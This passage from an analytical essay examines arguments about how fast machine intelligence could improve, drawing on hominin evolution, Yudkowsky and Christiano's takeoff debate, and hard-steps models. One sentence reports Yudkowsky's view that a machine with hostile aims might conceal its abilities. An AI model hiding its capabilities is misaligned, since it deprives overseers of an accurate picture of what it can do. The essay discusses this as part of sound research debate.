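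Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 with a version of the continuity argument. Stones have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. Each rise came with a new mental capacity, so he thought a further capacity would probably bring a higher status than ours. He couldn't say what that capacity would be, but a mouse couldn't have described personhood either. He concluded that we should avoid creating beings with this higher status, because they might be justified in sacrificing people for their own benefit, as people sacrifice animals in medical research.

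Two past steps are weak evidence for a third, and Buchanan can say that accountability is the last step, much as Deutsch says of explanation. One problem with Buchanan's position is that persons drew the threshold and put themselves above it. Figdor thinks that ranking species morally by their cognitive abilities is circular, because differences between evolved capacities can't by themselves make one life more valuable than another. If that is right, greater intelligence can't justify a claim by humans to higher moral standing than chimpanzees, or by a superhuman mind to higher standing than humans.

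## What human evolution suggests about the pace of machine intelligence

Agar's advice to avoid creating beings with a higher moral status than ours assumes that people would know beforehand that they were about to create them. Whether they would know depends partly on how fast machines improve as they approach and pass human ability. Hominin evolution is the only known case of minds reaching that level, so people who expect machine intelligence to rise suddenly often cite it, and people who expect a gradual rise have to explain it.

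In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed every human at this work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it was certain to follow. But the process could die out if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to judge which outcome is more likely, drawing some of his main evidence from the hominin brain.

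### How improvement could feed on itself

Yudkowsky starts with a chain reaction in uranium. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows when k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out when k is below 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

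For a machine that improves itself, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and the delay is the time one round takes. A round takes years if the machine has to wait for a new chip factory, but far less time if it can rewrite its own software or rent more computers.

Someone who expects the process to die out could argue that steady gains in ability require exponentially more work. Suppose 1,000 units of work produce a gain of log₁₀(1,000) = 3. Putting those 3 units back to work raises the total gain only to log₁₀(1,003) ≈ 3.001, and further rounds add even less.

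### What Yudkowsky infers from hominin brains

Yudkowsky thinks the hominin record is hard to reconcile with rapidly diminishing returns. In his example, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each gain had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first, but it was only a little over half as long.

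Yudkowsky admits that the species names may not divide the mental change into equal parts. He relies on brain size, tools, campfires and throat anatomy, which together look to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress. But progress can also accelerate because selection for intelligence gets stronger, in which case each unit of selection may have achieved no more than before, or even less. He answers that mutations with very small benefits usually disappear, so evolution would have stalled if the benefits had shrunk much. This sets a minimum for how much each step helped its carriers have children, but not for how much it added to intelligence, because being slightly cleverer than one's rivals could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen if hominins preferred the cleverest mates, but he doesn't think it explains the whole record.

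Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. He describes human brains as about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, while the neuron counts given earlier suggest a factor of about three. Either increase is far less than a hundredfold, which counts against the idea that each gain in ability requires vastly more hardware. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between the species to better algorithms, or ways of processing information, so he thinks we can learn little from the factor of four about the effect of size alone. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that more capacity explains nearly all of the difference, the increase in size improved ability even more than he supposes.

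His argument from energy is more original. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and further thinking were of little use, selection should favour a smaller brain and the use of that energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have brought more benefit than other uses of the energy. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

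This is a good reason to think that returns on thinking stayed high while brains were growing, but it doesn't show why. Thinking may have become more valuable because each generation had more to learn from its elders, and a machine wouldn't necessarily benefit in the same way. Human brains have also shrunk since the last ice age. This may mean that the returns have levelled off, which Yudkowsky considers plausible.

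He adds that if every advance had been harder than the one before, other species should have caught up while the leader struggled. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest, but chimpanzees haven't developed even a simple language. Extinct hominins weaken this argument, because humans had close competitors until about 40,000 years ago. But those competitors belonged to our own branch, so he can still ask why no other branch caught up.

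None of this would matter for machines if engineers were worse at improving minds than natural selection. Yudkowsky thinks they should be much better. By a standard formula, a mutation that raises the number of offspring by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is

2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

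or about 22,000 years for humans. An engineer may be able to copy a better design into every machine in a day. Engineers can also plan ahead, whereas selection needs each intermediate form to be useful. That may be why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things, although they work very well.

Selection had hundreds of millions of years to build the parts of the brain that humans share with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky grants this but thinks it applies to the early stages of building machine intelligence. If engineers took 80 years to build a machine with the mind of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, since evolution took so little time to get from one to the other.

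He concludes that a machine able to improve itself will either stall or improve explosively, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. Hominin evolution provides the least support for this last step. The record may show that better brains remained worth having, but natural selection made the improvements, and no hominin ever redesigned its own brain.

### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known reply comes from the AI safety researcher Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up culture. Their survival depends on other things, so fairly simple changes that selection did not favour may have been able to make them much better at all three. Once such abilities began to affect how many children hominins had, selection improved them quickly. On his account, the trait that evolution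 selects for changed continuously, and the jump appears only in traits that had not been selected for.

Unlike evolution, AI developers want useful abilities from the start. If a simple change would make a system ten times as useful, somebody will probably make it, so no large gain should go undiscovered for long. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about profit all along would not have had such a large gain left to make.

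The reply fits much of what is known about hominins. Selection acts mainly on individuals, and a hominin who taught others might gain little from it even if the group gained a lot. But the reply works only if the simple changes existed and developers are better than evolution at finding their equivalents.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questions both assumptions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He saw only a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Under the copying formula given earlier, raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent doubles how long a skill lasts, so a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. If so, the jump came from the way culture works rather than from a lack of earlier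 selection for it, and machines might reach a similar point even if developers aim carefully at usefulness.

Ngo estimated a 30 per cent probability that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Researchers do overlook good ideas, and many lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. The longer a good idea goes unnoticed, the more computing power may be available when somebody tries it, and the larger the jump could be. Developers also control a network only indirectly, because they choose the data and the goal but an automatic process sets the parameters. If they train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that wider abilities follow, their approach may resemble evolution more than Christiano allows.

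These objections are reasonable, though Ngo himself called the arguments speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting very fast change. Researchers are also less likely to overlook an idea for long today than in 1969, because many companies now compete and have a strong incentive to try whatever their rivals have missed.

Yudkowsky's own answer, which the Astral Codex Ten post quotes, is that chimpanzees are "nearly useless because they're not general". Building a nuclear power station requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal ever evolved a separate talent for each. Hominins evolved brains for chipping stone and outwitting one another, and those brains were general enough for nuclear engineering. He accepts that developers who aim for generality should see a somewhat different curve from the one evolution produced, but he doubts that they will get a long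 period of partly general, moderately useful machines. He compares true generality to powered flight, saying that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew at all rather than enlarging one that almost flew.

The post also argues that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and again between chimpanzees and humans, with enormous ones. The counts given earlier, for macaques in general, give increases of about 4.4 and 3.1 times, so the smaller increase went with the larger change in power. This is good evidence that increasing the same quantity can have very different effects at different points. It is weaker evidence of a sudden change in the brain, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but built power stations only in the last century.

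### Machines start with human culture

Those 300,000 years suggest another reply to Yudkowsky. If accumulated culture explains most of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees, that difference grew as skills and the ability to learn them reinforced each other, slowly at first, rather than coming directly from a small improvement in brains.

Language models don't have to start such a loop, because their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. The knowledge in that writing is available from the beginning, and it grows only gradually until machines add a lot to it themselves. On this view, progress should depend on how well each model uses this shared knowledge, so there is little reason to expect a repeat of the human jump. But models' ability to use the knowledge could still improve abruptly.

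Yudkowsky considered a version of this argument in 2013, that the large gain may have come from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once, when hominins began to pass on knowledge by language. He replied that humans may be barely past that threshold. People transfer skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas a machine could copy everything it has learned into a thousand others. He also considered the opposite possibility, that a little shared knowledge brings most of the benefit and a lot more adds much less. The printing press is evidence against this, since it made an existing way of sharing knowledge cheaper and large gains followed.

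He similarly questions the universality claim, which says that humans have already crossed the last threshold of generality. He notes that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, which suggests that humans are only just able to think about such things.

A more recent form of the evolutionary argument compares evolution to the training of a neural network. Evolution slowly produced humans, who learn much faster than evolution does and whose achievements far exceeded anything their genes had supplied. Training might likewise produce a system that learns on its own much faster than training could teach it. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes this analogy. An important difference is that genes don't record what an animal learns. Before culture, nearly everything an animal had learned died with it, and ending that loss made a huge difference. A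 network's parameters keep what it learned in training, and developers can copy them, so there is no comparable loss to end. There may be a smaller loss, because a model usually keeps little of what it works out while people are using it. A method for storing and sharing that knowledge could bring a noticeable jump in ability.

### How fast gradual progress can be

These writers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. As AI Impacts notes, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, but by this he means that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows nearly 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years,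 while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore probably count as moderate by Bostrom's definition, and it would be faster than any growth the world economy has known.

Even steady progress in AI could therefore look sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the point that AI could improve at a constant rate and still have little effect on the whole economy until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the same post considers a simple case in which machines can replace people in any work and the value of what they produce triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy grows like this:

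| Year | Output of machines | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output doubles in the fifth year. It almost doubled over the previous four years, and ordinary growth in human output would have completed that doubling, so this case just qualifies as slow by Christiano's definition. Yet machines produce less than 4 per cent of the total in year 1, and a government that watched only economic growth would have noticed little. If machine output quadrupled every year instead, the same prediction would fail, although progress would be just as smooth.

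The economy may also be a poor guide to what machines can do. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful systems off the market, and thinks a machine with hostile aims might conceal its abilities. Against the idea of a sudden explosion, Christiano argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. That order makes a gradual acceleration more likely, but it doesn't determine how many months or years would separate the two.

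About 500 million years have passed since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared. The human line separated from that of chimpanzees roughly 7 million years ago, which is 1.4 per cent of that time. AI research is about 70 years old, counting from the mid-1950s, and the same share of its history is about one year. The Astral Codex Ten post makes this comparison and rightly calls it forced, because engineers need not divide their time in the same proportions as evolution did.

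### How wide the human range is

How suddenly machines seem to overtake people also depends on how much people differ in intelligence. Yudkowsky observes that we usually picture a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. A machine below that range appears to make no progress for decades. On a wider scale that also includes bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees, all humans sit close together near the top, so a machine improving at a steady rate would pass all humans in a short time. Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence*.

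Human brains differ little in design, but small differences in design can produce large differences in performance. People share nearly all their genes and the same brain structure, yet the physicist and mathematician John von Neumann did extraordinary work with a brain of roughly ordinary size. The similarity of human brains therefore doesn't tell us how long machines will take to cross the range of human performance.

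Chess programs took 30 years to improve from amateur to champion level, much longer than the first programs had taken to reach amateur level. In 1967, Mac Hack became the first program to play in human tournaments, at the level of an ordinary amateur. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs kept improving, and by 2013 one that did 2.8 billion operations per second was far ahead of Kasparov.

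In Go, by contrast, programs improved quickly near the top of the human range. Around 1968, the first serious Go program could beat only complete beginners. By 2012, a program could beat a leading professional if it started with four extra stones on the board, a large advantage. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without that advantage. Going from beating beginners to beating Lee took nearly half a century, but the last part took only four years. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether AlphaGo was a break with earlier progress, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

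In mathematics, AI has so far advanced much faster than human intelligence evolved. In 2020, most versions of GPT-3 couldn't reliably add three-digit numbers. By 2025, AI systems were solving enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In November 2026, Claude supplied key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI thus went from struggling with primary-school arithmetic to helping solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics in about six years. But calculators could add perfectly long before 2020, so the starting date depends on which machines we count. A mathematician also chose the general approach to the Riemann proof.

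The three cases give no single figure for the width of the human range. Researchers also put far more money and computing power into language models than anyone had put into chess in the 1970s, so machines may have crossed the human range in mathematics quickly as much because of that effort as because the range is narrow. The range can also look narrower when we follow one machine instead of a whole field. In 2017, a later version of AlphaGo started with random moves, played against itself, and after three days surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. The claim of a narrow range is therefore more plausible for a single training run whose method already works than for a field that is still looking for a method.

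### Why no score places a machine between two species

No single scale measures mice, chimpanzees and AI, so we can't say that AI has passed the mouse and is approaching the chimpanzee. The Astral Codex Ten post imagines a machine whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 gets an article in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The example explains well how growth at a constant rate can seem sudden. But an IQ score only ranks a person among other people, so a mouse has no IQ, and one machine can't be three times as intelligent as another in this sense.

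Animals of the same species also share a set of abilities. Any chimpanzee that can use a stick as a rake can also climb, recognise its relatives and remember where it found fruit. Because chimpanzees have similar brains and lives, a chimpanzee's score on one test is evidence about its other abilities. A chess program can beat every human and do nothing a mouse does. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, yet better than one at a great variety of problems involving text. Its score on any one of those problems would be almost no evidence of where it belongs in a ranking of species.

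This is a problem for his own example of a machine at the level of *Homo erectus*. He accepts that engineers might match that species on most tasks without building anything like its mind. If they did, the short step from *Homo erectus* to us would be weak evidence of how long the next stage of engineering should take.

### Predictions and the record

Christiano's test is still unresolved, since world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years. The record to late 2026 does bear on other parts of the disagreement. Language models improved through many versions, each useful before the next appeared, and the average error of networks fell smoothly as they grew. Christiano's argument predicts this pattern, which fits less well with the expectation that AI would consist of toys and narrow specialists until somebody discovered how to make a truly intelligent machine.

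In a conversation with Ngo published in 2021, Yudkowsky called GPT-3's abilities "some evidence" for a view close to Christiano's. But in a conversation with Christiano from the same series, he offered a counterexample, a program called EfficientZero that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought that this result, if true, refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI. He added that he was having trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor would have needed, which would show whether there had been a jump.

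Mathematical work in 2026 supports Yudkowsky on a different point. A machine contributed to one of the field's greatest results while the world economy was growing far more slowly than Christiano's first doubling requires. Machines can evidently become very good at one kind of work well before they greatly affect total output. But mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy, and a machine that could do most paid work equally well should affect output much more.

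The record provides the least evidence about self-improvement. Programmers at AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving machine would either stall or break through if it had no outside help, but these systems have a great deal of help, so they don't test his prediction. A modest acceleration under these conditions would fit Christiano's expectation of mediocre self-improvement, but it could also be the early part of the process that Yudkowsky expects.

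### Why a single lineage is weak evidence

Hominins are one lineage on one planet, and they are not a random sample, because anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must descend from ancestors who evolved it. This would be true however rarely intelligence evolves.

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used this fact to argue that minds like ours are very unlikely to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) set out his reasoning in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's stable lifetime of some 10 billion years, and Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few planets that produce observers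 will tend to do so late in their star's lifetime.

Carter explained the long wait before humans appeared by one or two "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the time available. The chance of completing n such steps within time t rises roughly as tⁿ. On planets where all the steps occur, the last therefore comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time, which is half for one step and 80 per cent for four. Later estimates suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for most plants, in 1 to 1.9 billion years. Humans would then have appeared 70 to 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period, which fits three or four hard steps better than one.

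Yudkowsky gives the example of people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which normally takes much longer. Nearly everyone fails, but those who succeed spend an average of about 50 minutes on each lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred. Their times therefore don't show how hard each lock was, except that a lock opened within seconds was probably not one of the hard ones. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are very short compared with the billion years or so that should separate hard steps on Earth, so he concludes that any very improbable step probably happened earlier, before there were apes.

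That seems to conflict with the eight published lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compared, all of which include the origin of *Homo sapiens*. The two positions are compatible if the wait for humans began with the first animals, hundreds of millions of years ago, and was mostly over before the first apes evolved.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose that the early Earth could not support complex life, and that humans evolved when they did because the environment had only recently become suitable. If so, the timing of life is connected to that of the planet, and Carter's coincidence can be explained without an improbable event. They also suggest that traits that seem to have evolved only once may have existed in other lineages that died out, a possibility that earlier supporters of hard steps had recognised. The extinct hominins show how easily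 that can happen. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to Carter's model but don't claim to have refuted it.

If they are right, a path like that of the hominins may be less exceptional than Carter thought, which would make it somewhat better evidence about how minds improve in general. If Carter is right, much of the path depended more on luck, though a step that was unlikely in evolution isn't necessarily difficult for engineers.

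Observer selection also affects the evidence for Yudkowsky's central claim, that the returns on better brains held up. A lineage in which those returns shrank early would have stopped at the level of a crow or a baboon, unable to study its own evolution. Any species that can study its evolution will therefore find that returns lasted at least until it reached that level, even if they usually run out much sooner.

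Yudkowsky replies that it would be a strange coincidence if improvement became much harder just above the human level. Bostrom adds that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could develop a technological civilisation, because we developed one soon, on an evolutionary timescale, after we became capable of it. Both are good reasons to expect some room for improvement above the human level, but neither shows how much room there is or how quickly a machine could improve.
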